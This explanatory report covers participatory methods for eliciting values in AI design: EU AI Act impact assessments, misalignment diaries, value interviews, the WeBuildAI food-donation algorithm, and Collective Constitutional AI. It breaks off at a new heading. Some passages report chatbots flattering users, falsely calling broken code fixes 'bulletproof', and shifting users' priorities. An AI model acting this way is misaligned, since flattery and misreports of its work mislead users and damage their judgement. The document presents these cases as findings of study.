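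Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It does not apply to the companies that develop systems for others. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do the assessment before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include many used in education, employment and law enforcement. Companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set the price of life and health insurance must do it too. The deployer has to describe how it will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they could suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then notify the supervisory authority of the results.

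Article 27 does not require deployers to consult the people affected. Recital 96, part of the Act's introductory explanation, says only that deployers could involve representatives of those groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. Part 4 of the FRAIA is more demanding than Article 27, which does not require deployers to show that the interference is proportionate. Straatman and colleagues expected the FRAIA to satisfy Article 27 at least in part.

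*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed this duty. According to the National Law Review, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the town introduced its fraud algorithm in November 2027 and did not redesign it, the town could wait until August 2030 to do the assessment.

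The amendment also makes the assessment easier. Deployers may refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap. This addresses a complaint most organisations made in the Dutch trials. The EU's AI Office must provide a template questionnaire, including an automated tool, to simplify compliance. One employee could probably fill in the questionnaire alone, since Article 27 does not require a group discussion.

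Under Article 95 of the AI Act, the AI Office and member states are to encourage companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct. These codes can include commitments to have diverse development teams and to involve stakeholders in design. The 2026 amendment changed only the article's paragraph on the needs of smaller companies.

| Provision | Duty to assess | Duty to consult the people affected | Applies from |
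|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Yes, if the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk | Yes, but only "where appropriate" | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Yes, for certain deployers of high-risk systems | No | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 95 | No | No, but a company can commit to it in a voluntary code | 2 August 2026 |

Straatman and colleagues report the Dutch cabinet's position that all new high-risk algorithms developed by the government must undergo a human rights assessment, even those that do not use AI. Amsterdam gave welfare recipients and their advocates a larger role than a FRAIA requires when it asked them about its plans for a welfare algorithm.

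The duties for private products are weaker still. The operator of an app like Aerial would probably need a data protection impact assessment, because the app processes health data, and might have to ask patients for their views on that processing. None of these provisions would require the operator to let patients help decide when the app should send them to a doctor.

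## Diaries and interviews with chatbot users: finding values people do not state outright

A company may learn little if it only asks people what they value. People act on many values they have never put into words, and may struggle to name them when asked, as participants in the COPD workshops did. They also find it hard to imagine a system different from the one they know, so a chatbot user who is free to propose any change may suggest only a better way to word prompts.

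*Elicitation of situated values* (Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding out what matters to people at work. For a week, six participants photographed things they considered important and labelled the pictures. They also filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes imaginary people, such as one who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and asks how similar the respondent is to each. They then discussed their photographs in an interview. Participants found it easy to describe what was important to them but harder to link this to a value, and some could not. Two wrote whole sentences instead of labels.

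The three methods mostly pointed to the same values, with some exceptions. Achievement was not among a senior manager's main values in the questionnaire, yet in the interview he talked about results, recognition and pride. He had also taken a picture from his car in a traffic jam. A researcher might have grouped it with the pictures that another participant labelled "frustration about commute", but for the manager it meant relaxation, because he enjoyed being alone with his music. Six people are too few to show how often a questionnaire goes wrong, but the manager's picture is a good reason to ask people what their responses mean.

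### Two weeks of misalignment diaries

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, studied people who use language models as research assistants, for example to find literature or draft text. They recruited 12 researchers through their own academic networks, from fields including machine learning, design and the humanities. Two weeks before a workshop, they sent each participant an online form, called a misalignment diary, for recording moments when a response "didn't quite fit the situation". Participants noted what they had wanted and why, what was wrong with the response, what they did about it and how it turned out. Like value scenarios, diaries give people something concrete to react to, but participants choose the situations themselves, whereas organisers usually choose the ones in scenarios.

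Many entries described a model failing at its task, for example by inventing authors, quotations and sources or by garbling the information in a figure. Other answers were too narrow. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another complained that answers read like Wikipedia because they did not refer to the primary literature. Some participants disliked how the model behaved in conversation. It told one participant that its fixes to their code were "bulletproof" when they did not work, and another participant spent longer writing prompts than it would have taken to draw the picture by hand. A few participants reported no misalignment.

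Because the definition was so broad, some of these entries are ordinary complaints about quality, such as invented sources, which a developer can find without a diary study. The entry about slavery is more useful. Every publication on the list may have been real and relevant, so an accuracy test might have found nothing wrong. Only someone who wanted a view from outside the United States would have noticed that it was missing.

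### From a diary entry to a design idea

The participants met in four groups of three, one in person and three online, for about three hours each. They first discussed why the recorded moments had bothered them and which values were at risk. The organisers gave them no list of values and encouraged them to talk about the specific situation instead of using words like "fairness". Participants repeatedly mentioned research integrity and reliability, and they also named values that went beyond research, such as sustainability and human care. Each group then sorted its entries into clusters and chose one form of misalignment to work on.

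In the second half, each group wrote down what its members wanted to be able to do with a model. Participants picked images as metaphors for these goals, and the group annotated them with verbs and adjectives. The images were meant to help participants think beyond the chat window they were used to. Each person then designed an interface on a blank canvas, using a set of buttons, sliders, monitors and other elements.

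One participant, whom the paper calls P7, had asked ChatGPT whether a planned workshop was safe and what to do if people became distressed. ChatGPT suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis would conflict with the "lived experience" approach, in which researchers learn from those who have been through something themselves. P7's group decided they wanted a model that would help them work carefully with vulnerable people and reflect on their own role. P7 chose goat herding as a metaphor, because goats are less obedient than sheep and a few strays can ruin everything. A herder would want to know how likely the goats are to stray, on what terrain, and how much skill it takes to manage them. P7 therefore designed an interface that shows which assumptions about knowledge and reality an answer rests on.

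With such a statement, P7 might have realised that the advice reflected one school of thought. The model would still have given the advice, though, and a less experienced researcher might have followed it. With a value hierarchy, the same entry could have led to a simpler requirement, for instance that the model must point out the danger to people in crisis whenever a user considers recruiting them. The exercise made such requirements less likely because the organisers told the groups to write goals about the user's actions, not the model's. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that participants often struggled to connect an entry to a value and then to an interface.

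The other proposals show how differently participants saw their own part in correcting a model:

| What participants wanted to do | Interfaces they proposed |
|---|---|
| Adjust the answers | Sliders for trading one value against another; a way to rewind a conversation that has drifted |
| Understand what an answer is based on | A world map of the places it draws on, with a compass for changing the focus |
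| Use the model less | A daily limit; a guide to when the model is unlikely to be useful |
| Act together with other users | A shared library of efficient prompts |

A developer who only collects ratings of answers would probably not learn that some users want help to use the product less. A company that earns more from heavier use also has little reason to provide that help. Several participants also did not want to keep correcting a model. P7, for example, had no interest in learning tricks for writing prompts. Arzberger and colleagues therefore want tools for correcting a model to be optional, and insist that developers remain responsible for the harm their systems cause.

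The proposals exist only as sketches, and the paper leaves building the interfaces to future work. It reports no contact with the companies whose chatbots the participants used. Arzberger and colleagues believe that existing techniques could connect a slider to a model's behaviour, and warn that without this connection the interface would only appear to work. Diary writers also need a system to write about, so a team without a prototype could ask its future users to keep diaries about the tools they have now.

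### Asking why

Interviews are among the main ways researchers elicit values, according to *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021), a survey of the field. Value sensitive design has its own version, the value-oriented semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on anything the person mentions.

The interviewer typically asks the user to judge one feature, with a question such as "Is it all right or not all right for a chatbot to remember what you told it last month?" The interviewer then asks why. To explore a value tension, the interviewer can describe two groups who prefer different solutions for different reasons, and ask whose view is closer to the user's own. Questions like "What is trust?" tend to work less well, because people have ideas about trust that they cannot examine directly. They find it easier to talk about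 a specific event or a task they have just done.

In a standard example, an older person dislikes a video system that would let relatives check on them, and the interviewer asks why. The person is happy for the family to know that there are visitors, because then they will worry less, but does not want them to know who the visitors are. This answer shows a tension between reassuring the family and controlling information. When the interviewer asks why again, the person says that one visitor might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. This second answer makes clear that the value is privacy. Helena, who refused her children's camera without explaining, had much the same reason. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) still recommends following one "why" with another.

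Sometimes the interviewer has to name the value. Pommeranz and colleagues imagine someone who says it is important to be allowed to work at home. Asked why, she says she likes the flexibility to decide where she works. Further questions show that she wants to govern herself, which the researchers call autonomy, a word she has not used.

Market researchers use a similar technique called laddering, in which they ask "why" to get from a product to a personal value. If that doesn't work, they may ask how the person would feel without the product, or ask them to recall an earlier time. According to *Influence of personal values and the adoption of analytical tools* (2016), an in-depth interview typically lasts 60 to 75 minutes, and the interviewer needs a lot of experience to choose the right question for each person. At that rate, interviewing 12 people takes 12 to 15 hours, about as long as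 the four Delft workshops took in total. Each interviewee spends about an hour, while each Delft participant spent three hours in a workshop and kept a diary. However, interviewees do not hear what the others think.

After the interviews, researchers still have to code the answers, which means sorting them into categories. They write a manual that gives each category a label, a definition and usually up to three sample answers. They base the categories partly on their analysis of the topic and partly on what people said. The manual for one study, about cameras in a public square, is 36 pages long. In that study, one person thought filming was fine if it did not capture individuals, an answer that belongs under anonymity, which is part of privacy. Another thought the university might have a right to film because it owned the place, which belongs under property. Both people accepted the cameras,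 so they would have given the same answer in a yes-or-no survey. But if the cameras began to show faces, the first would have a reason to object and the second might not.

### Citizens invent their own AI agents

Diaries and interviews about existing products suit people who already use those products. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops held in 2024 and 2025 to find out what the general public values in AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision.

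The first two workshops had eight and six participants, among them students, priests, journalists and retirees. Participants completed a story about waking up to find that an AI agent had done something extraordinary or awful. They also built a total of 14 models of agents they would like to see, using materials such as Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, then described how each agent might help or harm the community it was for. The third workshop had 43 participants, including government officials, AI experts, and people from industry and non-governmental organisations. They worked in five groups to place the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, judge whether the agents would work, and list what government and industry would have to provide.

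Schneiders and colleagues draw three lessons from the series:

- **Meaningful engagement is difficult.** Each workshop had new participants. This brought in more points of view, but the people who made the models were absent when the experts assessed them, so they could not explain their ideas or object to changes. Schneiders and colleagues now think that participants should stay involved from the first idea to a possible product.
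- **Experts and the public may not speak the same language.** People disagree about what counts as AI or an agent, so the first two workshops began with a short introduction. The organisers, who work in a computer science department, admit that they are not objective and that their choice of examples may have steered participants.
- **Ideas are hard to translate into systems that someone can build.** The experts' comments were a first step. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that each model should next get its own feasibility study and prototype.

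The organisers drew these lessons from their own experience and did not compare their format with another. Their three-page paper does not list the values they found or report that anyone developed any of the 14 agents. Working with Lego may well help people think beyond the products they know, but the third lesson suggests that it also makes their ideas harder to turn into requirements an engineer can use.

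### People and harms these methods miss

Every participant in the Delft study was a researcher. ChatGPT's advice concerned people in crisis, who had more to lose from it than P7 did, but they came up only because P7 thought of them. Pommeranz and colleagues planned a phone app for recording values, but designed it for direct stakeholders, since indirect ones may see no reason to make the effort. People who have given up on chatbots or refuse to use them will not keep a diary about them either, and surveys of chatbot users leave them out. Citizen workshops can include them, because participants can build a model of an AI agent out of Lego without ever having used one.

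A diary also depends on users noticing that something is wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right than those who talked to a non-flattering one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering version more and thought its answers were better. A user has no reason to record a pleasing answer as misaligned, and the other person in the conflict never sees the conversation. The researchers also found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, though those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

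Chatbots can also shift users' priorities in ways that are hard to notice. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had instructed the chatbots not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. Even so, participants who chatted then gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones than those who read the text, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities had shifted, so a developer could not have identified these people by asking for their opinions. Someone interviewed straight after using a chatbot may report priorities that the conversation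 has just altered, so it would be safer to interview users beforehand or to wait.

Researchers can find some hidden problems by reading the conversations themselves. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) analysed a career-counselling chatbot's conversations and identified nine values that mattered in them, including truthfulness and sensitivity, and 32 ways the chatbot failed to uphold these values. Some of the chatbot's information was wrong, which a person seeking advice might not have realised. But a transcript does not show what the person did next.

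Whoever reads the conversations, diaries or interviews also decides what they mean. Pommeranz and colleagues counted "work-life balance" as self-direction, although a parent who uses the phrase may be thinking mainly of their children. They also warn that researchers who define the relevant values too early may miss others. In the Delft study, two researchers sorted the material separately and then discussed their interpretations. They did not calculate how often they agreed, because they wanted to bring out different readings rather than establish one correct reading. That is reasonable in exploratory research, but a product team could not tell how much the results depend on who did the sorting. The Delft researchers point out that they are academics studying academic work and that most of them are white Europeans, which affects the values they notice and put first.

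A language model could do the coding, but it would bring its own biases. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month. A model then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to a revised version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Its predictions matched the real answers moderately well, but it overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Each participant then examined the AI's inferences in a two-hour interview. Some objected that it had missed cultural nuances or made too much of things they happened to mention. Still, 13 of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. People may therefore accept a plausible account of their values too easily, so a team that wants to check a model's coding should ask participants to describe their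 values before showing them the results.

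## A food-donation service: turning stakeholders' choices into a voting algorithm

Researchers can ask people to decide concrete cases and use software to infer how much each consideration matters to them, instead of interpreting what they say about their values in diaries and interviews. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food to charities. Stakeholders built the algorithm that recommends a recipient for each donation. The project became an early model for research on letting the people involved in a service shape its algorithm directly.

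Shops, caterers and other donors call 412 Food Rescue when they have food to spare. Employees known as dispatchers choose a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whatever was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The organisation wanted an algorithm to reduce this workload and spread the food more fairly. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time, but it can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less because many donors are in wealthier areas.

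### A model of each participant's judgement

The algorithm needed a list of factors, or facts about a recipient that could influence the decision. The researchers took them from *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, an earlier study of what 412 Food Rescue's stakeholders considered fair. They kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. There were eight: travel time; the recipient's size; the poverty rate, income and access to healthy food in its clients' neighbourhood; the time since its last donation; the number of donations it had received in three months; and whether the food was of a common type. The list omitted how fast an organisation could hand out food, although stakeholders had considered this important. The researchers also left out addresses and types of organisation, which might hint at clients'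 race or age and lead to prejudiced answers.

Participants then made pairwise comparisons, picking one of two options each time. A participant might choose between a pantry ten minutes away that received food last week and a shelter 35 minutes away, in a much poorer area, that has received nothing for two months. Each participant judged 40 to 50 random pairs in an hour, thinking aloud.

From these choices the software learned an individual preference model, which predicts what one person would choose. It gives every possible recipient a score,

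score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₈*x*₈,

where the *x*s are the recipient's values on the eight factors and the *β*s are the weights that best fit the participant's choices. The model assumes that a person's impression of each recipient varies a little around this score, so it expects some inconsistent answers when two scores are close. The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the simple sum was the most accurate.

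In the next session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, then adjusted the rules after trying them on a few pairs. Thirteen people later judged another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain their learned models.

Finally, participants checked which model represented them better. They answered 50 new pairs, and a researcher showed them graphs of both models without revealing which was which. Together they went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of the new answers and the written rules 78%. But the learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%, so at least one did little better than guessing, which would get 50%.

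Not every participant chose the more accurate model. One, who worked for a recipient organisation, preferred rules that were right 76% of the time to a learned model that was right 90% of the time. He thought that a policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case answers.

Eight of the 23 participants, including four of the six donors, left the study before this check. The final algorithm still counted their models' votes.

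### Combining the models with a Borda count

Unlike the COPD group, which had to agree on a single ranking on its gameboard, the Pittsburgh participants each kept a separate model, and the algorithm combined the models' rankings by vote. For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count turns the rankings into points. If there are *m* recipients, the one in position *k* on a ranking gets *m* − *k* points, and the recipient with the most points overall comes first.

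In this invented example, three recipients are available, and the models use only two factors, closeness and need, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Pantry A is close but not very needy (9 and 2), shelter B is far away and very needy (2 and 9), and club C is in between (5 and 4). The dispatcher's model multiplies closeness by 3 and need by 1, so pantry A scores 3 × 9 + 1 × 2 = 29. The table shows each score, followed by the Borda points it earns.

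| Voter | Weights for closeness and need | Pantry A | Shelter B | Club C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 3 and 1 | 29 (2 points) | 15 (0 points) | 19 (1 point) |
| Pantry worker | 2 and 3 | 24 (1 point) | 31 (2 points) | 22 (0 points) |
| Volunteer | 1 and 3 | 15 (0 points) | 29 (2 points) | 17 (1 point) |
| Total | | 3 points | 4 points | 2 points |

Shelter B wins if all three votes count equally, but in the real project they did not. All but one of the participants asked thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. If the three voters in the illustration have 46, 24 and 19 votes, pantry A gets 2 × 46 + 1 × 24 = 116 points, shelter B gets 86 and club C gets 65. The food now goes to pantry A, which is close but less needy, even though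 the voters' preferences are the same.

Participants favoured the staff because the staff run the service and know it best. Even the donors put themselves last or joint last, since they are not involved once the food leaves their premises. But only three staff members shared the 46 votes, while eight people from recipient organisations shared 24, so one employee's model counted about five times as much as one recipient's. The staff, whose habits had produced the uneven distribution, therefore had the most influence on the algorithm that would correct it. They gave much more weight to travel time and the last donation than to other factors, whereas the other groups weighted most factors more evenly.

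None of the people who ate the donated food built a model; employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues had interviewed such clients for their earlier study and found that they generally knew nothing about how food reached them. For privacy reasons, 412 Food Rescue also had no contact details for them. The participants had volunteered in response to an email. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had at least a bachelor's degree. They attended up to five individual sessions over a year, a much greater commitment than mass voting on short statements.

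A dispatcher makes the final decision, choosing from the algorithm's top twelve recipients. The dispatcher sees each recipient's Borda score and its average rank in each stakeholder group. Most participants wanted a person to make this choice. One employee pointed out that a computer would never know which organisation loves peaches and makes pies with them.

### Past donations, reallocated

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated over five months in 2018.

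| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance per donation | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Donations received by the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index (0 if all get the same, 100 if one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |

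The algorithm sent food to poorer areas and distributed it more evenly without making trips longer. Picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, but random selection ignores need and distance.

The comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it would in real use. It took account of opening hours and the kinds of food each organisation handles, but dispatchers face other limits too. A recipient can turn a donation down, and a volunteer has to agree to drive. A dispatcher might also pass over the algorithm's first choice. The results also do not show that participation caused the improvement, because an algorithm written by one engineer could also have favoured nearby organisations that had waited a long time. To test fairly what the stakeholders contributed, the researchers would have needed such an algorithm for comparison.

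All participants said that the organisation's openness to different groups made them trust it and the algorithm more, and eight became more positive or sympathetic towards 412 Food Rescue. One employee was surprised that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed, and wondered whether she had been listening mainly to those who complained. That openness also lowered one volunteer's trust in the organisation, because she saw that its staff put little weight on poverty and food access.

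Some of the goodwill may have been towards the researchers, who had spent hours with each participant and conducted the interviews. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it.

### What followed

Lee and colleagues built the tool into software that 412 Food Rescue already used, and planned to test it next in daily work. There seems to be no published account of that test. UT Austin's undated *Current Projects* page describes a partnership with an international food rescue organisation and work on using the method at a larger scale, but reports no results.

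Researchers have since reused the data. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) used the models of 18 stakeholders to test ways of learning a formula that combines different people's interests into one score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) used the choices of 19 participants.

Other projects have taken up parts of the method. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), researchers asked online workers about policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) proposes to simulate a decision among several parties by modelling each party's interests, but leaves open how to identify those interests. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) gives participants more control at the start than the Pittsburgh project did, where the researchers selected the factors. A citizens' committee allocating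 funding first defines the areas in which projects should make a difference, and these areas become part of the formula.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

A preference model is only useful if a person's choices reflect lasting preferences. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a harder decision: which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of invented patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with their details reordered to make them harder to recognise.

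In the larger of their two studies, which had 52 participants, people were about 99% consistent on three easy pairs. On three pairs that divided the participants, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time, compared with nearly half the time for someone choosing at random. Only five people never changed an answer.

Carelessness does not seem to be the reason, because people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice. They were least consistent when their own model gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for anyone building such models, because close choices reveal the most about how a person weighs one factor against another. Some systems use active learning, choosing each question based on earlier answers to learn as much as possible from it. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that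 how well this works depends on how much people's answers vary. The Pittsburgh pairs were random, so they included easy choices too.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. Models of the same person on different days agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, not much more than the 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling itself, because models of an imaginary participant who always followed the same rules agreed on only 89%.

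*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, confirmed the basic finding by analysing the kidney choices of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the least consistent participants made wrong predictions up to 16 percentage points more often than models of the most consistent participants. Predictions for the least consistent group also tended to get worse over time.

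Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer factors in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which, because the choices look the same in both cases.

These were members of the public making hypothetical decisions about kidneys. People who deliver or hand out food every week may have steadier views on who should get it, but Lee and colleagues did not repeat any pairs to test this. Boerstler and colleagues think that 80% to 90% consistency is good enough for some purposes but not for deciding who gets a kidney. The stakes are lower for food donations, since an organisation that loses a carload of bread because of someone's mood that day can get the next one.

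### What a choice leaves out

Two people can make the same choice for different reasons, and those reasons can lead them to different choices in another case. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about which patients should receive a kidney. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because the patient might not look after the new kidney. Others held the patient responsible for past behaviour. If a patient stopped drinking years ago, the first reason loses most of its force but the second does not. A model trained only on cases where both reasons lead to the same choice would predict the same answer for both groups.

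Interview participants also described rules that a weighted sum cannot represent. One cared whether a patient had children but not how many, since losing a parent is terrible for one child or two. A weighted sum has to count two children twice as much as one. Others ignored small differences, or thought that time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or similar rules. In Pittsburgh, participants could write a threshold into their own rules, but the learned models smoothed it out. Some participants chose their own rules over the learned model because it had picked up a pattern they disagreed with, such as giving ever more weight to larger organisations.

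A pairwise comparison also does not let participants reject both options. In Pittsburgh, they could not answer that the food should be split, or that 412 Food Rescue should look for donors in poorer areas. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), Robertson and Salehi raise a similar objection to algorithms that assign children to schools. They argue that satisfying individual preferences as far as possible can hold back social justice when good school places are scarce. Families found one such system hard to navigate, and it made segregation worse.

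In *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023) question whether collecting people's preferences amounts to real participation, and propose ten dimensions for judging how far people without technical training take part. The stakeholders at 412 Food Rescue went beyond answering questions by writing rules, choosing between models and dividing up the votes. But the project already had its purpose, factors and voting method when they joined. When asked about alternatives to the Borda count, three of them could not think of any.

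Combining people's preferences can also work against minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a method from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), a forerunner of WeBuildAI that dealt with self-driving cars. The method averages everyone's weights instead of counting votes. They imagine a majority and a minority, each unanimous. By their formula, a 30% minority that disagrees with the majority on half of all pairs wins about 26% of the disputes. If the groups disagree on five pairs out of six, the figure falls to about 13%. If both groups misreport their weights to gain an advantage and reach a point where neither can do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

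These figures do not apply to a Borda count, although Feffer and colleagues note that it does not necessarily prevent strategic voting. Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone could manipulate their algorithm, because each model affects many future donations that its owner cannot foresee. Their participants also disagreed fairly little. All favoured poorer areas, and every group put distance among its top three factors. Lee and colleagues think that a more divided community might have to debate the matter in public as well as vote. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a ranking rule designed to give proportional results over a series of decisions.

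### Whether building a model makes people reflect

Lee and colleagues expected people to change their minds. They asked participants both to choose between pairs of organisations and to write rules, so that participants would notice and resolve contradictions in their own judgements. One volunteer had favoured large organisations in some pairs and small ones in others. While writing rules, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then tested that principle on further pairs. In a survey like the kidney studies, this change would have counted as instability.

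One staff member found that her two models disagreed. The pairs had reminded her of daily work, and her choices between them favoured short trips, while her written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods. After comparing both models carefully, she chose the one learned from the pairs, because travel time and the last donation mattered most in practice. If the researchers had used only one method, they would have missed one of these priorities. Her choice also kept her close to the existing practice that the organisation wanted to change.

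People rarely reconsider their choices just because they are given the chance. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, participants had to confirm every choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time, even on the pairs where their answers varied most. The Pittsburgh participants spent 60 to 90 minutes with a researcher who showed them where their models and their answers conflicted. These sessions probably prompted much more thought, but they would be expensive to offer to thousands of people.

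Nobody checked whether the participants would have chosen the same model a month later. A team could find out by repeating a few close pairs after some weeks, showing people any answers that had changed and asking why. Participants could then discard the later answers if they had been tired or distracted, or retrain the model if they had thought of a better reason. Asking why may change some answers, since four of the 20 people Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed changed an opinion while explaining it.

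## Rules for chatbots written with public input

The Pittsburgh researchers could spend hours with each participant because only a few kinds of people take part in one city's food donations. A general-purpose chatbot has millions of users who ask about many subjects, and no workshop could include someone from every group the chatbot affects. Developers have instead put the same questions to about a thousand people or talked at length with a few communities.

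The results feed into a document that describes how a model should behave. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its document a constitution. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. Anthropic also uses a constitution directly in training, through a method called Constitutional AI. A model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and these choices guide further training. The more common method relies on people's ratings of answers, which don't state the values behind them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than ratings.

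### A thousand Americans write a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to replace the company's principles with the public's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools could not match the sample by race.

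The researchers also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They cite a survey from March 2023 in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. The filter may therefore have removed a large minority, including people whom chatbots would affect anyway, for instance because an employer or a public office uses one.

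Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The instructions explained that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. Each person had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding any. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, since people in pilots without examples had been confused about what to write. Seven of these came from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes but did not discuss anything with one another.

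Moderators reduced the statements to 275. Most of their criteria were uncontroversial, such as excluding duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks. They also removed statements that training on a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. A participant who wrote this may have been serious, but doing so would have required the company to build something new. Under IEEE 7000, the demand could have become a requirement for the organisation.

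### Selecting statements that both opinion groups accepted

A simple majority vote would let a large group outvote a small one on every statement. To prevent this, the researchers had software sort participants by how similarly they voted, which produced two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. (Together these make 92 more than the reported sample.) They then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

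consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

With more than two groups, the formula multiplies the shares for all of them. Two invented statements show the effect:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants who agree | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 62% | 86% | 0.61 |
| Second | 86% | 85% | 86% | 0.73 |

The two statements are equally popular overall, but the first has much less support in the smaller group and gets a lower score.

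Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers went down the ranking of statements until they had 95 ideas from the public. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so the second statement would have been included but not the first. A statement equally popular in both groups needs about 85% agreement to reach this score. Huang and colleagues matched the number of ideas to avoid adjusting the training method, and they acknowledge that other cut-offs would have been possible.

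*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair because a statement most people like can fail if one group dislikes it. But the formula protects only the groups the software finds. If 5% of participants have a disability and are spread evenly across both groups, a statement they all reject can still score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. The Borda count used in Pittsburgh would not have protected them either.

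Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". All the instructions carried the same weight, although some probably mattered more to people than others, and nobody decided what should happen when two conflict.

### Two constitutions and two models

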